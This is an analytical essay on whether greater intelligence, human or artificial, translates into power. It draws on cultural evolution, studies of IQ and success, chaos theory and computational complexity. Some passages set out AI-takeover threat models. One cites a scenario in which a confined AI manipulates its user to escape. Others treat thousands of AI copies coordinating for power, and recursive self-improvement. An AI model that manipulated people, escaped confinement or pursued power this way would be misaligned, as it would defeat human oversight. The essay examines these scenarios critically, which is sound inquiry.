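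The anthropologist Robert Boyd and two colleagues think Pinker gives too much credit to improvisation. They accept in *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning, but they don't think anyone is clever enough to work out alone how to live in a place like the Arctic. The Netsilik, who live around King William Island in northern Canada, had to know which caribou skins were warmest, how to make a lamp that burned seal fat without soot, and how to find a seal's breathing hole under the snow. They had no springy wood for bows, so they made them from driftwood, horn and antler, and lashed a web of sinew along the back to stop them breaking.

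Ice trapped Sir John Franklin's expedition near King William Island in 1846. It was the best-equipped expedition Britain had sent to the Arctic, with a large library and food for three years. All 129 men died, mainly from starvation and scurvy. Boyd notes in *Culture* that Inuit had raised children in the region for at least 700 years. In 1903 the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen reached the same island and spent two winters there. He asked the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

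The two expeditions differed in more than knowledge. Amundsen had only six companions to feed, and Franklin's men may also have suffered from lead poisoning. The Netsilik lived in small groups, so more than a hundred sailors might have struggled to feed themselves even with good local knowledge.

The experience of the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland is stronger evidence. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members, and the survivors followed custom by burying the dead with their possessions. The group lost its kayaks, bows and three-pronged fishing spears. The survivors remembered these tools and needed them, since without them they couldn't hunt caribou and caught few fish, though fish were plentiful. Yet for about 40 years they couldn't work out how to make the tools. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862 and showed them how, the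 Polar Inuit took up the tools immediately and their population grew.

### Copying the best hunter

Boyd and colleagues point out that copying saves people the trouble of learning for themselves, but that this saving doesn't make a population any better at adapting. Suppose the right hunting method yields 10 units of food, a wrong one yields nothing, and finding the right one uses up 2 units. People who learn for themselves end up with 8. The first imitators keep all 10, so imitation spreads. But conditions change, and as more people imitate, they increasingly copy other imitators whose methods are out of date. Once imitators are right only 80 per cent of the time, they also average 8 units, so imitation stops spreading and people are no better off than if nobody had copied.

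The population gains only if copying helps people acquire better methods. People can learn for themselves when the evidence is clear and copy when it isn't. They can also start with a good bow and make small changes, about half of which will improve it, whereas a large random change will usually make it worse. And they can copy whoever is most successful. A hunter might copy the shape of his bow from the best bow-maker in his village and the sinew lashing from the best hunter in the next. He could end up with a better bow than anybody has made before without having any new ideas.

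The modern kayak keel in West Greenland came from a combination of reasoning and luck. When guns arrived, hunters found that a kayak veered off course before they could take aim. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which didn't help. He then fastened a wooden plate to the stern, imitating a ship's rudder, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him anyway. Embarrassed by how crude their plates looked, they hid them below the waterline, where the plates turned out to steady the kayak well enough for shooting. Over the next 50 years, small improvements turned the plate into the modern keel.

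Sometimes people follow a useful practice without agreeing on what it is for. Women in Fijian villages avoid certain fish while pregnant or breastfeeding, which reduces poisoning from toxins that are particularly dangerous at those times. They all observe the same taboos but explain them in quite different ways. Boyd and colleagues acknowledge that the same readiness to copy can spread useless or harmful habits.

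### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Boyd and two colleagues tested whether people can improve a device without understanding it. They asked French students to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a one-metre sloping track. The students could move a weight along each of the wheel's four spokes. The wheel turns faster if the weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start if they are placed unevenly, so that its centre of mass begins in the right position.

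The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. The researchers paid students more if their own wheel and their successor's were fast. Afterwards, each student took a ten-question test on which of two wheels would be faster.

On their last attempts, the first students in the chains averaged 123.6 metres an hour, or about 29 seconds for the track. The fifth students averaged 145.7, or about 25 seconds. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains had made roughly 70 per cent of the possible improvement. But understanding hadn't increased, since the first students scored 4.60 on the test and the fifth scored 4.47, a difference too small to be meaningful.

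In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. The wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who received a theory, 32 got one that covered a single factor, 18 got an irrelevant one, and only 6 got one that covered both factors. Students who received a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, partly because they tried a narrower range of wheels. In *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing?* (2019), an announcement of the results, Boyd says that intelligence is important for human adaptation, "but it is not enough".

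Critics think the experiment understates the role of reasoning. François Osiurak and colleagues argue that people need technical reasoning, the ability to work out how objects will act on one another, both to learn a technique and to improve it. In 2021 they reported a partial replication in which students' understanding rose along with the speed of the wheels. In their view, social learning gives people material to reason about.

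Some of the original results also support the critics. The students scored better than guesswork on the test. Each weight had 12 possible positions, which allows 20,736 wheels, although many are nearly alike, and a chain tried only 25. The students concentrated on the more promising arrangements instead of placing the weights at random, and the researchers say this certainly sped up the improvement. A person can have a useful sense of which wheels to try without being able to explain what makes them fast.

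The task was also easier than most inventing. The students were improving a working wheel that somebody else had invented, they knew which parts they could move, and they received an exact score within half a minute.

### Small steps and thresholds

Copying and small changes work well when a slightly better design gives a visibly better result. This is true of bows and wheels, so a group can gradually arrive at a design that none of its members could have worked out. The reliance on copying also explains why equally intelligent groups can have very different tools, and why a group can lose a tool it badly needs.

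The atomic bomb is much harder to explain in this way. Less than a critical mass of uranium produces no nuclear explosion, not even a small one, so people who kept whatever worked a little better would have had nothing to keep. The physicists needed a theory to know that anything lay beyond the threshold, and to find signs of progress before they reached it. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor from layers of graphite and uranium. They counted neutrons as the pile grew, and Fermi used the counts to predict which layer would start a self-sustaining reaction.

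Reasoning can also save time. The bomb was tested in New Mexico six and a half years after Hahn detected barium, while the kayak keel took half a century to reach its modern form. But the bomb also had a government with $2 billion to spend, while only a few hunters worked on the keel. The physicists had also inherited a great deal of knowledge. Meitner could calculate the energy of fission over Christmas because others had spent about twenty years measuring the masses of nuclei.

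It is also unclear how much of human intelligence evolved before culture. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, think humans evolved from an already highly intelligent ape and only later came to depend heavily on culture. *The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that the most advanced human mental abilities evolved because they helped people pass on what they had learned. If both are right, some intelligence came before the first technologies, and much of the rest evolved among people who already depended on tools and teaching.

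## Does more intelligence bring more power?

Inventors can add a great deal to human power and keep very little of it for themselves. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and was buried in an unmarked grave. James Watt, who had built a weaker kind of engine a generation earlier, died rich. Watt had a wealthy partner, Matthew Boulton, and an act of Parliament that extended his patent to 1800. These advantages can explain why he did better, without assuming he was much more intelligent than Trevithick.

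Patel uses Trevithick as an example in his essay on intelligence and power. When he defined intelligence in conversation as the ability to achieve one's goals, the other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realised that, even more oddly, the definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

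### Authority, trust and tools

A definition of intelligence that includes power is useless for predicting, for example, whether an AI system that improves at mathematics will also get better at running a country. Patel therefore tries a narrower definition, roughly the ability to handle abstract ideas and rotate shapes in one's head. Under that definition, more intelligence might not bring more power, and he thinks that at the very top it more or less doesn't. Physicists don't run the world, and he suggests that extreme power may be more closely related to height than to this kind of intelligence.

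He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about how much power intelligence brings, because they reward strategic reasoning and leave out most of what brings power elsewhere. Outside games, he argues, people become powerful mainly by having the authority and trust to get many others to work with them. For example, an American president can send an aircraft carrier across the world because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate, and this power doesn't depend on how well he is thinking that day.

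The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took a similar view a year earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery" concepts and split them into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They define power as the ability to modify one's environment and think it matters more than intelligence for judging AI's effects on the world. For example, a system may excel in tests but have no access to a bank account or a factory.

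Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on human history. People today can change their surroundings far more than their distant ancestors could, with much the same brains. In their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that human intelligence is special because of people's mastery of tools, including AI, rather than their biology. They also argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design.

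### Test scores and pay

Income is a rough measure of power, since money buys other people's work. Jay Zagorsky (2007) followed 7,403 Americans for 25 years and found a correlation of .30 between their intelligence test scores and their later incomes, which means the scores predict 9 per cent of the variation in income (.30 squared). If scores and incomes both followed bell curves, about 60 per cent of people with above-average scores would also have above-average incomes, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

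Other things predict success about as well as intelligence does. Strenze (2007), in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, combined the results of many longitudinal studies, which measure the same people early in life and again later. He concluded that intelligence is a powerful predictor of education, occupation and income, but not an overwhelmingly better one than parents' social status or school grades. Marks (2022), in *Cognitive ability has powerful, widespread and robust effects on social stratification*, makes a stronger claim for intelligence. Using two American surveys that began in 1979 and 1997, he disputes the common argument that family background is the dominant influence. Part of the disagreement is about what to call a strong effect. A measure that correlates at .30 with income may predict it as well as any other single measure and still leave nine-tenths of the variation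 unexplained.

The link also seems to weaken at the extremes of pay. PsyPost's *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall* describes a study that followed the careers of 59,387 Swedish men for 11 years. Men with higher intelligence scores generally earned more, but this pattern did not hold among those with very high or very low pay.

### Chief executives and politicians

Sweden is a good place to study this because its army used to test nearly every young man. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, uses the results for 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, of whom 26,000 later ran a company. At 18, each man took tests of reasoning, vocabulary, technical understanding and spatial ability. In the spatial test, they worked out how pieces of metal would fold, which is close to what Patel means by rotating shapes. A psychologist also interviewed each man and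 scored him on qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

The median chief executive of a large company (at least $1.3 billion in assets) had scored in the top 17 per cent on the cognitive tests. About 220,000 of the men had done at least as well. Fewer than one in five of these executives were in the top 5 per cent. The interview score was the best predictor of who would run a company, followed by the cognitive score and then height. Patel was therefore wrong about height, at least for Swedish business.

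When Adams and colleagues combined the three traits, the median executive of a large company was in the top 5 per cent. But more than 100 times as many other men in corporate management had a better combination and did not get such a job during the seven years of the study. The traits also accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay in these jobs. The researchers concluded that such traits may be necessary for reaching the top but are not sufficient.

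These results are weaker evidence against a link between intelligence and power than they seem. The median executive of a large company was in the top 0.1 per cent for income. If intelligence scores and incomes follow bell curves and correlate at .30, the figure from Zagorsky's American data, a man with that income would be expected to score in about the top 18 per cent, which is almost exactly the Swedish result. The match is partly luck, since the two figures come from different countries. But the calculation shows that the most powerful people will rarely be the most intelligent even if intelligence helps everyone gain power, because people who reach extreme positions have usually had many other advantages. So the fact that physicists don't run the world is only weak evidence that intelligence doesn't help.

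Many positions are also filled from a small group. If a king leaves his throne to the cleverest of his ten sons, and the sons are no cleverer than other people on average, the heir will typically be in about the top 7 per cent. In a kingdom of ten million, some 670,000 subjects would be cleverer than the heir, but none of them was a candidate. Something similar happens in family firms. Adams and colleagues found lower scores among chief executives who came from the founding family but hadn't founded the company themselves. They suggest that these firms accept lower scores by choosing from so few people, though the heirs may make up for it with connections and early business experience.

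Some people also don't want power. Knüpfer and his colleagues suggest, according to Science Norway, that many of the most intelligent workers may think the pressure and uncertainty of running a company aren't worth the money. If so, the correlation between intelligence and high office understates how much intelligence would help someone who wanted such a position. That matters for AI because an AI system might not share these workers' reluctance.

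*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) examined all of Sweden's municipal politicians and national legislators to see whether less able people take over politics. An earlier draft, which covered only the municipal politicians, reported that they were on average significantly smarter than the population and also better leaders. Economists have reasons to expect less able politicians, because capable people give up more income by entering politics and benefit from good government even if somebody else governs.

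Swedish politicians don't seem to score well only because they come from privileged families. Dal Bó and colleagues found at best a weak trade-off between choosing competent politicians and choosing socially representative ones, mainly because politicians from low-status families were strongly selected for ability. This is good evidence that voters and parties in Sweden favour ability. It doesn't show that the ablest politicians end up with the most power, and a one-party state may choose its officials quite differently.

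### Clever people and clever countries

Patel thinks intelligence benefits societies more than individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly related to how well the country does. The proposed reason is that a person's intelligence also benefits other people. On this account, more intelligent societies save more, cooperate more and can organise projects as complicated as making semiconductors. Trevithick gained little from his engine, but Britain had many people like him, and Patel thinks they helped it build an empire.

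A strong correlation between countries' average IQ scores and incomes does not by itself show that people benefit from their neighbours' intelligence. Suppose each extra IQ point raises a person's own income by 1 per cent and benefits nobody else, and all other differences in income are due to luck. Luck will often outweigh a ten-point difference between two people, but it nearly averages out across a country of ten million, so average incomes would follow average scores almost perfectly. To show a wider benefit, researchers would have to find that a ten-point difference between countries goes with much more than a 10 per cent difference in income.

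Cause and effect would still be unclear. Rich countries feed and school their children better, which raises test scores. In many countries, average scores rose by about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, far too quickly for genetic change to explain. The data are also poor. The psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen compiled the best-known table in 2002, using test results from 81 countries. Some of those results came from small or unrepresentative groups, and they estimated scores for another 104 countries from those of neighbouring or similar ones.

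Patel's main point doesn't depend on these tables. Nobody could make a modern computer chip alone, however intelligent, because the work takes thousands of specialists, using machines that other specialists built. But it is hard to credit a country's power to the intelligence of its people. Britain in Trevithick's day, for example, also had coal, a navy and a government that protected trade.

### The gap between species

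All these studies compare people with other people. Those who expect great power from AI often reply that people differ very little in intelligence compared with the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Even an important cause will seem to matter little if it varies little. In Zagorsky's data, scores accounted for 9 per cent of the variation in income. If people's scores varied ten times as widely, with the effect of each point and everything else unchanged, scores would account for 91 per cent and the correlation would rise from .30 to .95.

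This is a good reason not to treat a correlation among humans as a limit on what a much more intelligent machine could do. But the calculation assumes that each extra point keeps having the same effect, which is the point in dispute. The Swedish study of pay gives some reason to doubt that assumption, since the link between pay and test scores disappeared among the highest earners.

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is a single case, and accumulated culture accounts for part of the gap in power between them. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and lived in small bands of hunter-gatherers for most of that time. An outside observer 100,000 years ago might not have guessed which of the two species would build cities.

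Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a human brain doesn't bring much power without tools and knowledge. But access to tools and knowledge isn't enough either. Chimpanzees raised in human homes, surrounded by human tools, don't learn engineering. An AI system trained on human writing would start with much of the knowledge that early humans lacked, so the long time people took to become powerful is a poor guide to how long a machine would take.

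Narayanan and Kapoor also question comparing AI with unaided people. They argue that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who are using AI. This is most convincing when people contribute something the system lacks, and less so in chess, where a person with a strong program can do little better than play the moves it suggests. Her intelligence adds almost nothing to the moves, although she still has authority over the program and can decide whether to play at all.

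The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines have left people far behind at chess, but they expect this to be rare. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events such as elections. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are as good at it as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they meant people using technology, not unaided brains. They think skilled forecasters with good data and simple computer tools are already close to the irreducible error, the part of the outcome that nobody could predict from the available information.

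If they are right about elections, greater intelligence would barely improve election forecasts, but they could still be wrong about engineering. The gap between humans and chimpanzees shows that a difference in intelligence can lead to an enormous difference in power, but not that every further increase will do so.

### Can anyone plan to be trusted?

Patel treats authority and trust as separate from clever scheming, but winning trust is partly a skill, and people can plan how to get authority. In 1922 Stalin became general secretary of the Communist Party, a post that gave him influence over appointments, and he used it to fill the party with officials who owed him their jobs. Several of the rivals he defeated had better reputations as thinkers and speakers. His rise can be read as evidence that his position mattered more than intelligence, or that he saw a path to power his rivals had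 missed.

The Swedish research supports the idea that skill with people matters. The interview score was a better predictor than the cognitive tests of which men would run a company, and psychologists gave it when the men were 18, before most of them had much of a career. The timing matters because calling people socially intelligent because they became powerful would repeat the definition that made Stalin a genius. Since the psychologists measured the skill first, the study could have found that it was unrelated to power.

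Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives a successful politician has. But companies now train AI systems largely on valuable tasks such as writing software, and he doesn't think skill at these tasks is strongly correlated with power. His warning against treating progress in programming as progress in politics is reasonable, but it depends on what companies choose to train AI systems to do and how well skills carry over from one subject to another. Planning a large program and planning a political campaign may have more in common than they appear to.

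Even great skill may win only limited trust. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in the same essay that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, AI could still have plenty of influence, because most people who follow a leader or hire an adviser expect to benefit. Some kinds of trust also take time to earn. A bank will lend more readily to a firm with 20 years of accounts than to one that only describes its prospects well, and a new firm can't build up that record any faster, however skilled it is.

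Unlike most technology, authority is partly a contest. Better engine design can give everybody a better engine, but an election still has only one winner even if every candidate becomes twice as persuasive. If everyone became much more intelligent, people could therefore gain much more power over nature while each kept about the same power over the others. An advantage in intelligence that only one side had would matter far more in such a contest.

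### A thousand copies

A reader who replied to Patel pointed out that human groups have to bring together people with different abilities, such as a physicist who can design a weapon and a politician who can get others to build it. The politician usually ends up with the power. The reader argued that one AI system might have both kinds of ability, and that thousands of nearly identical copies of it could work together towards shared goals. On this view, Patel should not compare AI with individual people, because a system that can copy itself is more like an organisation.

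The argument that AI systems could bring power because they can be copied is strong, but much of it isn't about intelligence. A company that hires 1,000 more workers becomes more powerful without any of them becoming cleverer. Running more copies of an AI system adds power in a similar way, and the number of copies depends on how many computer chips somebody can obtain. Copying also isn't unique to intelligent programs, since a company can copy a calculator program a million times. Intelligence matters because the copies have to work out what to do and divide the job among themselves, which calculators can't do.

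Numbers can make up for a lack of skill in some tasks. A thousand copies of an AI could answer a thousand telephone calls at once, or each try a different route to the same result. Other tasks, such as choosing a chess move, are harder to divide. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. Advised by several strong young players, they gave him a very difficult game, but he won in 62 moves.

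Copies may agree on a plan more easily than people do, but being identical also makes them worse at noticing its flaws. Suppose a manager follows the majority view of three advisers who are each right 80 per cent of the time. She will be right about 90 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 80 per cent of the time if they are copies that all make the same mistakes.

Copies of an AI may not share a goal. Two copies that work for rival companies, for example, would have opposing instructions. Copies that did share a goal could avoid much of what human organisations spend on supervising employees and settling disputes. Patel expects power to come from collectives of this kind rather than from a single AI that outthinks everyone, and he predicts that automated firms will outcompete everybody else in the ordinary way. He and his critic disagree mainly about whether intelligence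 would be the main reason for AI's power, and less about whether AI could become powerful.

### Playing with the same cards

One way to separate intelligence from power is to define intelligence as success with equal resources. In an ordinary card game, a weak player with good cards can beat an expert, so the organisers of a duplicate bridge tournament pass the same hands from table to table and compare each pair with the other pairs who held those cards. Differences in the scores then mostly reflect how well people played.

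By the same method, a judge could give two planners the same money, staff, information and time and see which one achieved a set aim more often. Most of Stalin's apparent genius would disappear in this test, because his rivals would have the same secret police. Legg and Hutter's formula similarly tests different agents in the same environments, so an army or a fortune would be part of the environment and every agent would start with it. People go wrong when they use the short verbal definition and judge somebody by what he achieved with resources nobody else had.

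Under this definition, we have to find out whether more intelligence brings more power by observing people or machines that start with equal power but differ in intelligence.

People still have to agree on what counts as a resource. A telephone directory clearly does, but a planner's education or pleasant face is harder to classify. Copies of an AI system are also hard to classify. If both sides must use the same number of chips, a system gets no credit for running many copies unless it uses those chips better. If the number of chips is unlimited, the test measures the combined effect of intelligence and the number of copies. If a human contestant may use an AI system as a tool, this becomes the test Narayanan and Kapoor prefer.

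The result may also depend on how many resources each person has. A log driver might beat an engineer when each has only a pole, but lose badly when each has $250,000 to spend on a dam. The length of the test matters too. *Why intelligence isn't a thing* distinguishes what someone can do from what they can learn. A child may have few skills but learn quickly, while an adult with a certain kind of amnesia may be an expert but unable to learn anything new. The adult would do better than the child on a short test, but might do worse on one that lasted for years.

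Equal starting points are rare outside tests, and a large head start can keep a less skilled competitor ahead for a long time. Suppose one investor earns 7 per cent a year and another earns 5 per cent. If they begin with the same amount, the better investor will have about 1.8 times as much after 30 years. If the weaker investor begins with ten times as much, the better one will need about 122 years to catch up.

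## What limits the outcomes that planning can reach?

The better investor who starts with a tenth of the money catches up after 122 years. Many obstacles to a plan likewise only delay it, but others stop every planner, however intelligent. For example, no plan can get a message to Mars faster than light. It can be hard to tell which kind of obstacle a planner faces, because someone who can't remove an obstacle may still find a way around it.

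### Errors that grow

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially until they ruin any detailed forecast. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), from AI Impacts, examines what this means for an AI far more intelligent than people. It starts with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 claim that a vast enough intelligence could calculate the whole future from the present position of every object and the forces acting on it. The paper argues that this would take exact knowledge of the present, because approximate knowledge of a chaotic system's present state doesn't give even approximate knowledge of its distant future.

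Suppose an error starts at size ε₀ and grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.72, in each period of length τ, the error-growth time. If the planner can tolerate an error of size Δ, her forecast lasts for a time

*T = τ × ln(Δ ÷ ε₀)*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Measuring a thousand times better makes ε₀ a thousand times smaller. Since ln 1,000 is about 6.9, this adds 6.9 error-growth times to the forecast, whether it lasted for 5 of them before or 50. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 6.9.

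Heninger (2023) works through the case of pinball, in which uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom grows as large as the disks. A player who could locate the ball to a tenth of a millimetre could predict only three or four bounces. To predict all 12, she would have to measure its position about a million times more precisely.

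Weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but Heninger and Johnson say that after about 10 days they are worse than guessing from a place's past weather. Short-range forecasts have improved steadily, and Heninger and Johnson guess that this is because forecasters have used exponentially more computing power on a problem that gets exponentially harder. The problem may be even harder than that. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones. If so, each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less time than the one before.

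Chaos leaves some things predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Minneapolis on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact motion isn't, though in more complicated systems the statistics can change unpredictably too.

They also suspect that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make people harder to manipulate. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but they say it is still unclear how far this affects the brain as a whole. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a kind of scenario that such unpredictability would undermine. A confined AI says something to its user that slightly changes her tone of voice with the next person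 she meets, starting a chain of events too intricate for any human to understand. Such a plan depends on predicting every link in advance. Ordinary fraud doesn't, because a swindler can watch how his victim reacts and change his story.

### Steering without a long forecast

A planner who can act more than once doesn't need a forecast that covers the whole plan. Suppose a ball's distance from its intended path grows fivefold every second. Uncorrected, an error of 0.1 millimetres would grow to about 24 kilometres in 12 seconds. But if the planner measures the distance once a second, to within 0.1 millimetres, and pushes the ball back by the amount she measured, the ball is at most 0.1 millimetres off course after each push and at most 0.5 millimetres off before the next.

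She needs a steady supply of information to do this. The range of places the ball could be grows fivefold each second, which adds log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of uncertainty. Her measurements have to supply at least that much information every second.

A chaotic system can be easier to steer than an ordinary one because it responds strongly to small pushes. It keeps passing close to many repeating motions without settling into any of them. In *Controlling Chaos* (1990), Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed that a controller can wait until the system comes close to the desired motion, then hold it there with small, well-timed adjustments. The controller can learn what it needs from past measurements, without equations for the system. Later that year, other physicists used the method to switch a real device between two repeating motions at will.

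Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) used the same sensitivity to bring a chaotic system quickly to a chosen state, and found that their procedure worked even with noise. NASA engineers had already done something similar in the early 1980s, when they wanted to send ISEE-3, a probe with little fuel left, to a comet. Where the pulls of the Earth, Moon and Sun compete, a slight change of speed can greatly change a probe's path, so the engineers used small bursts of fuel to send ISEE-3 past the Moon five times. It flew through the comet's tail in 1985.

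These methods work only if the controller can measure the system and act on it before the errors grow too large. Ott and colleagues' method also can hold a system only in motions it already has, and the controller may have to wait a long time for the right one to occur. The atmosphere is too big to measure and push in this way, and a pinball player can touch the ball only when it reaches the flippers.

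A planner can also choose a plan that doesn't need the forecast. In the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong, one reader wrote that a sensible user of a superintelligent AI would ask it for plans "that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". The St. Croix dam, for example, prevented jams without anyone predicting where a single log would float. The same reader pointed out that an AI could be far from omniscient and still be much better than people at most things. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos would limit a superintelligent AI, but argues that it could still outsmart humanity. Chaos rules out long, exact plans that nobody corrects along the way, but to show that an outcome is out of reach, someone would also have to rule out every plan with corrections and every plan that avoids the chaos.

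### Problems that take too long to solve

A planner can know everything relevant about a problem and still not have time to solve it. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a disc on a smaller one. A child can learn the method, but each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. A stack of 64 discs needs 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves, which would take about 585 billion years at one move a second. More intelligence wouldn't help, because no shorter solution exists.

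Other problems may have a short solution that is hard to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994), Tom Bylander proved that, for planning problems written in a standard notation, deciding whether any plan exists is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists think no program can solve all such problems quickly, but nobody has proved it. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved such a limit for chess in 1981. They showed that if the game is extended to boards of any size, the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board.

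These results concern the worst case, so a program that solves a million problems in a second each but takes a century on the next one still counts as slow. Real problems are often easier because they have the features that make planning possible at all, such as parts that a planner can settle separately. In *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991), Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor found that the difficult cases of several standard puzzles cluster together. If a timetable has few restrictions, many solutions exist and a planner soon finds one. If it has far too many restrictions, the planner soon finds that no solution exists. The hardest cases tend to lie in between, where a solution may or may not exist.

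People also rarely need the best possible plan. Suppose a warehouse foreman has to rearrange stacks of crates and has plenty of floor space. Finding the plan with the fewest moves is intractable in the worst case. But he can set every crate that has to move on the floor and then build the new stacks, moving each of those crates at most twice. Any plan has to move each of them at least once, so his plan takes at most twice as many moves as the best one.

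Cryptographers want problems that are hard in every case, not just the worst one. A modern encryption key may have 128 bits. If the cipher is well designed, a thief who tried a trillion keys a second would need about five billion billion years, on average, to find the right one. As far as anyone knows, more intelligence wouldn't help him find a much faster way. He could still get the message without breaking the cipher, by bribing somebody who has the key or photographing the recipient's screen.

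### Facts that thought can't supply

Frisch and Peierls reasoned well about the atomic bomb but got its critical mass badly wrong because they lacked one measurement. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a present-day example in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He says that particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. If two theories fit every experiment so far, a physicist can't work out which is true, even if she finds one more elegant.

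Intelligence helps people choose which experiments to do. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium and a chemist has no idea which. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 tests on average. She can instead number the compounds from 0 to 999 in binary, with ten digits each, and prepare ten mixtures. The first contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. If the compounds don't interfere with one another, testing the ten mixtures identifies the right one, because its number has a 1 wherever the corresponding mixture kills the bacterium and a 0 everywhere else.

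She has replaced 500 tests with ten and can run all ten at once. Nobody could guarantee an answer with nine, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible patterns, too few to tell 1,000 compounds apart. If the bacteria take a week to grow, she has to wait at least a week for the answer, and she can't start the next experiment before then if it depends on that answer.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

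Economists call the output that one more worker or machine would add, if everything else stayed the same, the marginal return. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei proposes asking what the marginal return on intelligence is. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks it would make a substantial difference but would not transform the world within days. Its effect would depend on how fast the outside world moves, what data exist, how complex or chaotic the problem is, what people and their laws allow, and what physics permits.

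Amodei, who trained as a biologist, expects such an AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks more talent could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent, partly because the same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Scientists have known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He doubts that progress could be a hundred times faster, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and animal experiments take time.

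CRISPR is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because biologists spent part of those 25 years on experiments, including one in 2007 confirming that bacteria use CRISPR to resist viruses. Smarter scientists might have run these experiments sooner, but they would still have needed the results.

Amodei expects intelligence to loosen many of these limits in the long run. Researchers might, for example, find a way to learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he says that a candidate drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process in America or Europe, and that AI simulation may soon replace some of the slow tests. But a simulation can be only as accurate as the measurements it is based on, and regulators would have to compare its predictions with results from real patients before relying on it. More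 effective drugs would also need smaller trials, because detecting an effect twice as large generally takes only about a quarter as many patients.

New inventions also take time to spread. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Amodei predicts that AI will spread through the economy faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". Patel suspects that people blame slow adoption when the AI can't do the job. He argues that an AI should be easier to take on than a new employee, because it can read all of a company's documents in minutes. Amodei replies that large companies adopt Anthropic's programming tool months later than start-ups do, because their lawyers and security staff have to approve it. Since both get the same tool, this is fair evidence that customers cause some of the delay, though not necessarily all of it.

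Amodei's view of AI research has changed more. In a note to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wrote that AI would probably help to build better AI, but that diminishing returns would make the effect smaller than people might imagine. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of the essay objected that he gave no reason why AI should stay only slightly smarter than the smartest people for 5 to 10 years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed legal speed limits to prevent this process, known as recursive self-improvement, from running fully by itself.

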